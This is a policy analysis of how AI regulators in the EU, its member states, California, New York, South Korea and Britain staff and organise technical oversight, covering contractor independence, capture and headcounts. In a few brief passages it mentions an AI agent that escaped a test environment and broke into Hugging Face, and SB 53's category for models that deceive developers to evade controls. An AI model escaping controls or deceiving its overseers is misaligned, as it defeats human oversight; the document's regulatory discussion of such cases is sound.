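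The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, helps the Digital Services Act team study the algorithms of large online platforms. Its experience is most relevant to products such as ChatGPT, which fall under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Someone who has studied how a video platform recommends clips to teenagers would be useful in a case about a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but perhaps not in one about biological weapons.

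ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It also tracks real cyberattacks, so it may know whether criminals have got into real networks the same way a model got into a simulated one.

In 2024 the European Commission planned to fund pilot testing facilities for AI. These would mainly help national authorities check AI systems already on the market, and would produce training material for their staff.

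None of these public bodies sells tests to AI companies. But the JRC is part of the Commission, so a provider that accuses the Commission of bias is unlikely to accept the JRC as a neutral judge.

### What counts as independent

An expert is independent if nobody with a stake in the answer can reward or punish them for it. Independence is different from impartiality, which means being willing to follow the evidence. A consultant who depends on a company for half her income may still be impartial, and a professor with no ties to any company may ignore evidence against a view he already holds. The Scientific Panel's selection criteria list independence and impartiality separately.

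Panel members can't work for a provider of general-purpose models, advise one for money or have a financial interest in one, according to *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*. They publish declarations of interest and may not take instructions from anyone. These rules suit individuals, but the independence of organisations with many clients is harder to judge.

The clearest example is SecureBio, which reports in a review of its work in 2025 that it did several major evaluation projects with leading AI companies, including assessments of models before release. It licenses its evaluations to several of these companies. It also received grants from what it calls the Foundation Model Forum, presumably the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading AI companies.

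This work probably makes SecureBio's tests better, because its staff have seen how unreleased models behave. But SecureBio will also adapt existing evaluations for the Commission, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems (SecureBio, 2026). If the companies have licensed the same test, they can check their models against it before the AI Office does, and even train them for it. A good safety score would then be less informative than it looks. The tender partly deals with this by also requiring new tests that only the Commission has.

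A harder case would be if the Office asked SecureBio to evaluate a model that SecureBio had already assessed for the provider. SecureBio's staff would be checking their own earlier work, and a finding that the model was dangerous could embarrass both them and a client. The Office should give that evaluation to somebody else. It can still use SecureBio to evaluate other companies' models, but it needs an up-to-date list of SecureBio's clients.

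EU procurement rules let the Commission reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could harm the work. The Commission's 2025 *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, for chatbots that explain its digital laws, included a declaration on conflicts of interest. A contractor that tests frontier models should disclose at least as much as one that builds a chatbot.

A contractor that publicly campaigns for enforcement raises a question of impartiality. Among the known contractors, SaferAI comes closest to doing this, because it has published ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. If it helped evaluate a model from a company it had rated poorly, the company's lawyers would say that SaferAI had prejudged the result. Their objection would be stronger if SaferAI had signed an open letter asking for that model to be withdrawn. Neither the ratings nor such a letter would give SaferAI a financial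 interest in the result. Impartiality matters less when a contractor designs a test than when it interprets the results, since outsiders can check a test for bias.

Advisers who keep a university post are less exposed to pressure from AI companies, because a university normally pays them whatever they conclude. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* names three of the institute's researchers among the panel's members. But machine learning professors often need grants, computing time or early access to models, all of which AI companies can supply. Their students may also want jobs at these companies. A rule about a member's own employment and finances doesn't clearly cover a grant to a colleague. Members should declare such grants too, and stay out of a case if their own research group depends on the company involved.

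Contractors' independence from the regulator matters too, not only their independence from companies. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the first code of practice before it won the contract to assess sociotechnical risks. Nothing suggests that this made it lenient toward AI companies. But a consultancy that regularly works for one office may hesitate to report that the code it helped prepare has a serious gap, or that a promising investigation has found nothing.

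### People who move between laboratories and regulators

An engineer who joins the AI Office from a laboratory brings skill, but may also own shares in the laboratory, have friends there and keep its habits of thought. The EU's Staff Regulations forbid staff to handle a matter in which they have a personal interest, including a financial one, that could impair their independence. This rule also broadly applies to contract agents.

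Shares in a former employer are easier to deal with than habits, since an employee can sell the shares or stay away from cases involving the company. Someone who spent four years at Google may regard its way of testing models as normal and fail to notice what it leaves out. They may also see immediately that a test report omits the results an internal team would have looked at first. Banning them permanently from Google cases would waste this knowledge, but putting them in charge of one in their first month would invite a challenge. A reasonable compromise is to let them explain from the start how such companies work, but keep them off decisions about their former employer for a year or two.

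Where the new employer is known, staff who left the AI Office went to the British AI Security Institute rather than to a company. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, said in 2025 that national governments were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies.

Former EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if the work is related to what they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with its interests. This rule helps, but it applies too late to address the main worry, that people may go easy on a company while they still hope to work there. One-year contracts make that worse, because a technologist has to think about the next employer from the start.

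Departing staff may also have read several companies' unredacted safety frameworks and worked on the Commission's private tests. They have to keep this confidential, but a former official who helps design a company's training will still know what the regulator tests for. The Office can reduce the damage by replacing the tests that person knew.

### The argument about capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The argument that outside expertise invites it runs roughly as follows:

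1. The AI Office needs expertise that it doesn't have.
2. Most of the people who have this expertise depend on AI companies for money, access or future jobs.
3. People tend to favour those they depend on, often without noticing.
4. An office that lacks the expertise can't tell when the advice is slanted.

Therefore, the more the Office relies on outsiders, the more its decisions will suit the companies.

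The first premise is at least partly true, because the Commission wouldn't have opened the tender otherwise. The second is too strong if it refers only to money, since universities and public bodies employ many capable researchers. It is more convincing if it includes access, because outsiders can rarely study an unreleased model without the company's permission. Companies also shape the ideas that experts use. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers' criteria and know-how still partly determine what "frontier" and "safety" mean. Even a contractor with no company clients could base its thresholds on what the companies consider normal.

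The third premise is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from the AI Office. Critics often cite the drafting of the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, which is unsurprising because most leading providers are American. Their more serious complaint was that some 350 other organisations had less opportunity to take part and learned little about what providers said in the workshops. The Commission maintained that everyone had equal opportunities, and Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Whoever is right, the companies were lobbying openly on their own behalf, whereas capture through experts would be harder to see.

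Defenders of outside experts reply that experience with frontier models exists in only a few places, and the contracts support them. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FAR.AI has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and with a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST, and has red-teamed GPT-5, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*. In October 2025 the British government paid SaferAI about £64,000 to review the institute's risk assessment methods, awarding the contract without a competition for technical reasons, according to the notice on Find a Tender. If even the best-staffed public institute goes to one of the AI Office's contractors for a review, the Commission would struggle to find an equally experienced team with no connections.

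This is a good reason to hire these organisations, but it doesn't answer the fourth premise. If three governments use the same few contractors, they may also all make the same mistake. An error in one widely used biology test could lead Washington, London and Brussels to the same wrong conclusion, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

The Office can do most about the fourth premise. It can publish its contractors' interests, give the same question to two teams with different clients, and employ enough people who can check the answers. Disclosure is of limited use without such people, because an official who learns that a contractor also works for OpenAI must be able to assess the contractor's report to tell whether the conflict affected it.

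### What the Office has to be able to do itself

The Office's own technologists need to decide what each test is for, even if contractors build some of them, because whoever chooses the risk scenario and the threshold largely determines the result. If a contractor proposes counting a model as dangerous only once it outperforms the best virologists, someone at the Office has to ask why matching an ordinary virologist isn't enough.

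They also need to check finished work. Suppose a contractor grades 2,000 answers and gets 10% of the grades wrong. A technologist who rechecks a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^30). The check takes perhaps a day, but the technologist must know enough to recognise a wrong grade, which in virology may require a biologist on staff.

The Office should also run the tools in-house, because a test that only the contractor can operate is of little use in an urgent case or after the contract ends. It should have the source code, the test questions and written instructions, and its staff should run each tool at least once without help. Under the Commission's 2026 call, operations specialists handle procurement and contract management. They can check that a report arrived on time and has all its chapters, but a technologist has to decide whether to accept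 it.

The Office also needs to judge who is qualified to test models, both for itself and for providers, which have to hire outside evaluators under the code. It has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The same small firms may want both kinds of work, so the Office could end up reading a provider's safety report that its own contractor helped write.

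Continuity may be the hardest thing for the Commission to keep in-house. FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, while a technology specialist's first contract lasts one. By the end of the project, FAR.AI could be explaining the Commission's own tests to officials who arrived after the tests were designed.

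## Technical staff in national regulators and outside the EU

National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most AI systems in the EU, so member states need their own technologists. Their work covers a wider range of systems. Someone at the AI Office may spend months on one frontier model, while a counterpart in a national authority may have to assess a tool that ranks job applicants one week and software that scores exams the next.

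According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Anyone can complain to them. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems.

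Article 70 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, requires member states to give their national authorities adequate money, people and infrastructure. The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" who between them understand AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards. Member states must review these needs every year.

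An authority could probably meet the Act's requirement for "permanently available" staff with people on fixed-term contracts, as long as someone with the right knowledge was always there. The Act sets no minimum number, so a government that hires two engineers can argue that two is sufficient until they can't keep up with the caseload.

### Designated, empowered and staffed

Most published counts cover only whether a government has designated an authority. A designated authority may have no power to impose fines, and one with that power may still have no engineers.

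Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on ai-regulation.com, found that most were behind schedule one week before the deadline. By March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In June the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had partly done so or had a bill pending, and six had designated no authority.

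Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That brings the total to at least ten. It may be higher, because the lower house of Poland's parliament passed a bill in June.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping from September, looks much more complete, but it is best read as showing where supervision is heading. It found 72 bodies with a role under the Act in 30 European countries, and an undefined structure only in Bulgaria and Iceland. But it assigns a governance model to Austria and Belgium, where the Future of Life Institute had found only expected authorities, with none appointed.

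It is unclear even whether Denmark has designated a national supervisor. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the nine because a law naming the Agency for Digital Government took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. One possible explanation is that the 2025 law doesn't cover the labelling duties that had just begun.

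Some member states have also named their authorities before defining their powers in law. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), a survey of 21 member states, found in June that ten had only proposed laws to define the authorities' powers and set sanctions. Ireland was one of them, although it had named its authorities the year before.

None of these surveys counts technologists. By late 2026 at least ten states had designated their authorities, but it is unknown how many had staffed them properly. Staffing is less urgent now that the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, though some duties already apply. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, pointed out in 2025 that Germany could not effectively enforce the bans that had applied since February, because no authority existed even to receive complaints.

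### Germany's shrinking estimate

Germany gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulated telecommunications, energy and post. Its parliament has also published a detailed estimate of the staff this takes. Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, a report for the budget committee, list the new posts:

| Federal body | New posts needed |
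|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 35.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 |
| Central office for security-sector IT (ZITiS) | 8 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |
| Federal data protection commissioner | Cost given as €1.03 million a year, without a number of posts |

Of the Network Agency's 35.2 specialist posts, 24 are in the highest grade of the civil service, which normally requires a master's degree. The estimate doesn't separate engineers from lawyers. The agency would spend €3.9 million a year on specialist staff and €6.5 million on running costs, mainly for IT, a sandbox and a connection to the EU's database of high-risk systems.

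In its *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (October 2025), the digital industry association BVDW cited a plan to give the Network Agency 129 posts by 2027 and doubted that the agency could fill them, because skilled people were so scarce. By June 2026 the estimate had fallen to 45. A drop of about two-thirds in eight months suggests that nobody could predict the workload with much confidence. Schäfer and colleagues concede that an evaluation of the law may show a need to adjust capacity.

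The 45 posts are only an estimate of need, and funding for them depends on later budgets. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, August 2026) reported that the government planned no further posts in the agency's digital services and platforms area. The agency had by then taken on responsibility for the AI Act and the EU's Data Act in addition to the Digital Services Act, and Moraht called the gap between its staff and the calculated need huge.

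The Network Agency shares supervision with other authorities. Under the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), existing product regulators also check the AI in the products they oversee, and the financial regulator BaFin checks AI that banks and insurers use in regulated business. The 16 federal states supervise their own public bodies. The industry group KI Bundesverband warns in its *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) that a company selling a high-risk system to schools may therefore have to deal with a different authority in each state. States and municipalities bear €33 million of the law's €49 million annual administrative cost.

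Supporters of this division argue that sector knowledge matters more than general AI knowledge. Kilian (2026), in a statement to the German parliament, pointed out that BaFin already validates AI components in banks' credit-risk models and would only have to adapt that practice. This argument is convincing for finance but weaker for authorities with no such experience. BVDW feared that data protection authorities would struggle with product regulation and that several bodies would compete for the same few specialists.

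A coordination centre at the Network Agency is supposed to help by offering training and recommendations on how to test systems, though the recommendations are of little use to an authority without staff who can carry them out. The state government of Hessen welcomed the idea but doubted that the centre could supply the right expertise in time. It also noted that the other authorities would still have to examine systems themselves and decide whether they were high-risk.

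Under one clause in the government's bill, if the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the Act, it may use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two can't agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case. More technical staff would not solve this problem, because even if they proved that the system discriminates against some taxpayers, the agency might have to hand the evidence to the ministry responsible for the system.

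Under the bill before the Bundestag, the government must evaluate the whole structure within 18 months of the law taking effect. The deadline would fall in late January 2028, less than two months after the main high-risk rules begin. By then, the evaluation can show whether the authorities cooperate, but there will be little evidence of whether they have enough engineers to handle high-risk cases.

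### Spain, Ireland and Cyprus

Spain created an AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA is an autonomous agency of the ministry for digital transformation and serves as Spain's single point of contact. Because it works only on AI, it can build a team around that subject, and its engineers don't have to compete for attention with work on telecoms or energy. Other regulators still supervise AI in their own sectors. In June 2026 Spain's implementing law was still a proposal, so AESIA did not yet have a complete set of national rules to apply.

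Ireland did the opposite and named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. A National AI Office was due by 2 August 2026 to coordinate them and replace the enterprise minister as the single point of contact. If each of the 15 bodies hired two technologists, Ireland would need 30, and some of them might see one AI case a year. A central team of ten could specialise and gain experience faster, but it would have to learn how a hospital or a bank works for each case. The new office will therefore help most if it lends engineers to the 15 bodies, which would otherwise have to find their own.

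Cyprus gave every role to one official, the Commissioner of Communications. This suits a small country, which may be able to attract only two or three specialists, and companies always know whom to contact. But if one person left, the country could lose most of its expertise. The commissioner also approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems and then checks the systems they have certified, so finding a dangerous system may mean admitting that the office approved a poor certifier.

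Readers can learn little about any of this from labels such as "centralised". Cabas Arráiz classifies two-thirds of the 30 countries as federated and eight as centralised. The eight include Germany, despite its sector regulators and 16 states, but not Cyprus, which the Future of Life Institute uses as its example of a centralised model.

Small authorities can get outside help by proposing joint investigations with the Commission or calling on the experts of the Scientific Panel. A visiting expert can explain a test result in a difficult case, but someone in the country must first recognize that the case is difficult.

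### What a sandbox demands of its staff

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests a new AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authority, before putting it on the market. The original Act required every member state to have one by 2 August 2026. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, modelled on clinical trials for medicines.

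Companies join a sandbox voluntarily, unlike an investigation, and their aim is to meet the law, unlike in a research laboratory. Ahern expects the daily work to be preparing for the Act's high-risk requirements. These require the company to build a risk management system, test the product, set up quality controls and write the technical documentation. An official who supervises this work has to be able to judge whether the tests are any good.

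Suppose a company brings a tool that shortlists job applicants. In a trial with 600 men and 400 women, it shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The 95% interval for the gap of six percentage points runs from about 0.4 to 11.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about −12 to +24, too wide to tell whether the tool favours men or women. A technologist therefore has to set the trial's size before it starts.

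The number still doesn't prove discrimination. The official would check whether the men and women had similar qualifications, whether the company had trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and whether a seemingly neutral input, such as a gap in employment, stood in for sex. A lawyer would then judge whether the remaining difference is lawful. If the company retrains the tool, the company has to test it again on applicants whose data was not used to train it.

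At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report. Other authorities and certifiers should take it into account, so a mistake in it can affect their decisions too. Ahern thinks companies may stay away partly because the report doesn't give the product a presumption of conformity and the sandbox doesn't suspend the law. They may also worry about confidentiality, and following a harmonised standard may seem the safer investment.

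Ahern also worries that authorities in different countries will interpret the Act differently, so that companies choose the most lenient sandbox. Underqualified staff would unintentionally make this worse, because an authority whose staff can't recognise weak tests will approve more of them and may become popular with companies as a result.

Sandboxes also take a lot of expert time for the few companies they admit. Ahern notes that regulators with financial sandboxes have found them highly resource-intensive, and that simpler advice services can reach many more small firms. The Act still requires authorities to keep up with demand for sandboxes. An engineer who spends three months helping one start-up cannot work on complaints during that time, and should probably not lead a later investigation of that start-up.

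Tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox put staff under more time pressure. Under the German draft, if a company submits a test plan for a high-risk system and hears nothing for 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Suppose reviewing a plan takes one person ten working days and an authority has three reviewers, so they can finish about six plans in that period. If ten companies apply at once, four can start testing on members of the public without any expert having read their plans.

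### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and neither has an agency that resembles the AI Office. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. No state official has to approve the framework. The law divides the public work among three bodies:

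- the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, along with companies' summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use internally;
- the Attorney General can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation;
- the Department of Technology advises the legislature every year on whether to change definitions such as "frontier model", starting by 1 January 2027.

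The last task is the closest to the work of the AI Office's technologists. The department has to weigh evidence such as Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But it can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt it.

The emergency office may face the hardest technical question. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. An official has to read an escaped agent's logs to decide whether it deceived anyone or only used a hole in its test environment. The office has experience with cyberattacks,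 fires and earthquakes, but judging what an AI agent was doing is a newer skill.

SB 53 gives none of the three bodies a power like the one in Article 92 to test a company's model. Nor does it require them to have staff who understand AI, as Article 70 does. The Attorney General can hire expert witnesses for a lawsuit, as is normal in American courts. That works once there is a case, but it is less useful for noticing that a company has quietly weakened its published framework or left an important test out of its risk summary.

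New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, provides for a more specialised office within the Department of Financial Services. The Act applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. The office can write rules, must publish annual reports and can charge large developers for its costs. The Attorney General brings cases under the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

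The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, including their cybersecurity, so its staff know how to examine a company's risk controls. They have less reason to know how to elicit a model's abilities. Industry fees could pay for people with that skill without the office having to negotiate for the money in each year's state budget. Like California's bodies, though, the office will mainly read what companies send it, so its first recruits will need to be good at spotting what a report omits.

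### South Korea's ministry and institute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT applies it and also promotes the country's AI industry, a double role much like the AI Office's. The law requires the ministry to make two main technical judgements.

The first concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in areas such as health care, energy and hiring that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. A company unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the ministry to confirm. Officials have to look at what the system does and how much a human can still change the result. This work is similar to classifying a high-risk system in Europe.

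The second concerns the largest models. The government set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Operators of models above it have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry, and someone has to judge whether that work was adequate.

Much of the relevant expertise is in the AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. The AI Safety Institute studies risks and develops and runs evaluations, while the ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct a breach. Officials who doubt a report can consult researchers in a public body that the ministry already oversees, and those researchers can work on evaluation methods without also managing cases.

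The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A proper evaluation would cost a large developer far more than the fine. The pressure to comply therefore has to come mainly from the ministry's orders and the risk to the company's reputation, and both depend on technical findings that the public believes.

### British testers without an AI law

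The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute has many testers but no legal powers. The regulators that do have such powers employ their own technologists and apply older or narrower laws:

| Body | What it can act on | What it can't do under its own law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Nothing; it tests, advises and publishes | Compel access to a model or changes to it |
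| Ofcom | Illegal content and harm to children on the online services it regulates | Order a provider to reduce a model's general ability to cause harm |
| Data protection regulator | The use of personal data in training or running AI | Act on a danger that involves no personal data |
| Medicines and financial regulators | AI in medical devices or regulated finance | Supervise the same model elsewhere |

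Within these limits, Ofcom can demand information about a service's algorithms, require a company to demonstrate how they work, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its technologists need to understand recommendation systems, content filters and age checks. Technologists at the data protection regulator examine, for example, whether a model has memorised personal information.

The remits of UK regulators can overlap on one product. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had made of real people, and the data protection regulator opened its own soon afterwards. Ofcom had to assess whether X protected its users from illegal content, while the data protection regulator had to assess whether the companies behind X and Grok had used people's data lawfully. Both needed to know how the image generator worked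 and why its safeguards had failed.

If the institute, which has the country's best testers, finds that a new model can guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen, it can tell the company and the government. If the company releases the model anyway, no regulator would have clear authority to require a fix. Ofcom can act only if the problem falls under its rules on online services. The data protection regulator cannot act because the instructions contain nobody's personal data, and the medicines regulator cannot because the model is not a medical device.

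### When the tester can't give orders

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a useful definition of accountability from political theory. Someone must be able to observe what a company does, require the company to justify it, and impose consequences if the justification fails. The British institute is good at observing companies. California's Attorney General can impose consequences but depends on others for much of the observation. Splitting these functions between organisations causes problems when no organisation connects all three.

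The most obvious loss is access, because a company can end voluntary testing when a result would embarrass it. Testers who know this may hesitate to publish a harsh finding, even if nobody has threatened them.

A regulator may also be unable to use evidence gathered by a separate research institute. The institute's researchers may use an early version of a model, change their method halfway through, or promise the company confidentiality, all of which are reasonable in research. A regulator that wants to issue an order might then have to repeat the test. If its own staff can't run it, the regulator has to ask the institute, and the model stays on sale in the meantime.

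The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, employs expert reviewers and can also recall a device or withdraw its authorisation, so a reviewer who finds a flaw doesn't have to persuade another agency to act. According to Rost, who rates the FDA's accountability as strong, it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. But most of these were narrow systems, about three-quarters of them for radiology, and none used generative AI. Manufacturers also have to satisfy the FDA's reviewers before they can sell a device, an advantage that an AI regulator would not gain just by combining expertise and power.

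There is still a good case for keeping testers separate from regulators. Companies may show more, including unreleased models and failed safeguards, to an institute that can't fine them. Similarly, air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, because pilots and engineers are more likely to speak openly if their answers won't be used to punish them. A separate institute can also publish an uncertain result as a warning more freely than a regulator, which has to consider how the company's lawyers will use what it publishes.

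Separation can also make the evidence more credible. An office that suspects a company, tests its model and prepares the fine has an interest in confirming its suspicion. An outside team without that interest is a useful check. The institute's flexible pay and recruitment are another advantage, although a government could extend these to a regulator.

The argument from openness is strongest before a model's release, when the company can still fix what the testers find, and much weaker once the company has refused to fix it. Aviation investigators can offer broad confidentiality because another authority can ground the aircraft. Britain has copied this approach for AI but has not given any regulator a comparable power over frontier models.

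A government could keep the regulator and the institute separate but give the regulator the power to demand access and appoint the institute to run tests, much as the Commission can appoint outside experts under Article 92. The regulator would still need a few technologists of its own to decide when to ask for a test and to interpret the results. Voluntary tests before release could stay confidential unless they revealed a serious danger that the company declined to reduce. This exception would have to be narrow and written down in advance, because companies will share less if they can't predict when the regulator will see a confidential result.

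## Whether the regulators have enough technical capacity

Most complaints about a regulator's capacity concern its headcount, which is the easiest part to measure. Capacity means being able to carry out the law's duties on time, and well enough for the results to hold up in court. A regulator needs four things for that, and can lack any one of them while having the rest:

- people, meaning enough staff to read the reports, follow up complaints and run the cases;
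- skills, so that the staff between them understand each danger the law covers;
- money for salaries, contractors and the computing power that tests use;
- readiness to use the powers, meaning leaders who will sign a demand or a fine when the evidence supports it.

An office with 40 security engineers and no biologist has enough people but lacks expertise in biology. If an office has strong evidence against a company but its commissioners won't open a case, hiring more engineers won't help. Many national authorities have hardly begun to hire, so they clearly have too few staff. The AI Office is harder to judge because it has some of all four.

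### How many people work at the AI Office

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff and start work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December it had only about 85, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. Voss counted about 30 people whose job was to implement the Act. He said the Commission had promised 80 more for this work a year earlier, and complained that it seemed to have spread them across other tasks, such as international coordination.

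| Date | Whole Office | Working on the Act or on safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 (announced) | No figure | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 145 | 34 in the compliance unit, 38 in the safety unit | Soares |

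The Office therefore took about two years to reach the size announced for its first day. In autumn 2025 it planned to grow by 35 people, to about 160, by the end of the year, but by the following July it had grown by at most 20.

In the weeks around 2 August 2026, journalists reported different numbers of people who would use the new powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official gave Soares figures of 34 and 38, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined total of 71 for the two units.

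Most of these figures are compatible. The 36, the 38 and the "more than 40" from June seem to describe the AI Safety unit, and the small differences could come from departures or from counting trainees and seconded staff differently. Touzet's 35 is close to the size of either unit. But a case against a model provider needs both units, so counting only one understates the enforcement staff by about half. The best available figure is about 72, half of the Office. That is a little high, because the compliance unit also helps 27 countries apply the Act consistently.

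The number of technologists is less certain. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Parliament that most of the safety unit's 40 or so people had technical backgrounds, which means at least 21 or so. She didn't say how many of them know biology or have studied how models deceive their testers. A shortage of those skills would be harder to fix than a general shortage of engineers.

### The 38 extra posts and the 2027 budget

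In the reporting, 38 is both the size of the safety unit and the number of additional staff the Commission wants, which has caused some confusion. On 31 July 2026, McNeil described the extra 38 as a new team that the EU was rolling out that day. A day earlier, Soares had reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account fits the recruitment call much better, since applications were open until September and the Commission expected to hire about 40 contract agents during 2027. So the Office began enforcing the Act without the extra staff.

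The proposal is also smaller than the plan for 53 posts that Bertuzzi reported in November 2025. The Commission may intend to move the other 15 from elsewhere, or it may have scaled the plan down.

The 2027 budget has since become law. The member states accepted the Commission's proposed staffing tables in their position of 4 September, set out in the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 11 November, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). Parliament then approved it by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026).

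It is still unclear whether the AI Office will get its 38 people. The staffing tables, known as establishment plans, cover officials and temporary agents, but the Office is recruiting contract agents, whom the European Commission's *Working documents 2027* (2026) present separately. The increases that Parliament singled out went to areas such as research, border management and humanitarian aid. The Commission doesn't appear to have confirmed that the final budget covers the posts, and even if it does, they still have to be filled.

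Funding for everything other than salaries is also uncertain. In September the Council wanted to cut €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital projects including AI, and to freeze most spending on support costs at 2026 levels. These were opening positions, and the final deal may have been less strict.

Computing is probably a smaller problem for the Office than finding and paying people who can use it well. Testing a model through an API with 2.5 billion tokens, at an assumed €10 per million, would cost €25,000. Running a copy of the model's weights on 64 rented chips for 30 days, at an assumed €3 per chip per hour, would cost about €138,000. Ten tests of the second kind would cost about €1.4 million, less than the Commission set aside for its contractors' work on biological and chemical risks alone.

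The outlook is worse after 2027. The Commission has requested 2,500 extra posts across the EU's institutions from 2028, and said an earlier 5% staff cut had limited its ability to respond to urgent needs, according to heise online. But in September a confidential document showed that the institutions' funding was becoming a target for cuts, according to Euronews' *EU institutions face budget cuts as member states scramble for money* (2026). The Council already expects "stable staffing levels" in the EU's administration, so an office that wants to double in size would need an exception.

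### What critics have asked for

In December 2024, Voss asked for more than 200 staff in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. The units had 72 the following summer. If the Commission fills all 38 posts and nobody leaves, they will have 110 at the end of 2027, a little over half the number Voss wanted in place two years earlier.

He took the figure of 200 from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, for which Virkkunen had promised the same number, rather than calculating it from a list of tasks. He also pointed out that the British institute had more than 150 staff, five times the 30 people he had counted working on the AI Act. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets a whole institute, including its researchers and support staff, against part of an office. But the Office was plainly small for what it had to do, and it was still drafting the code of practice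 and several sets of guidelines.

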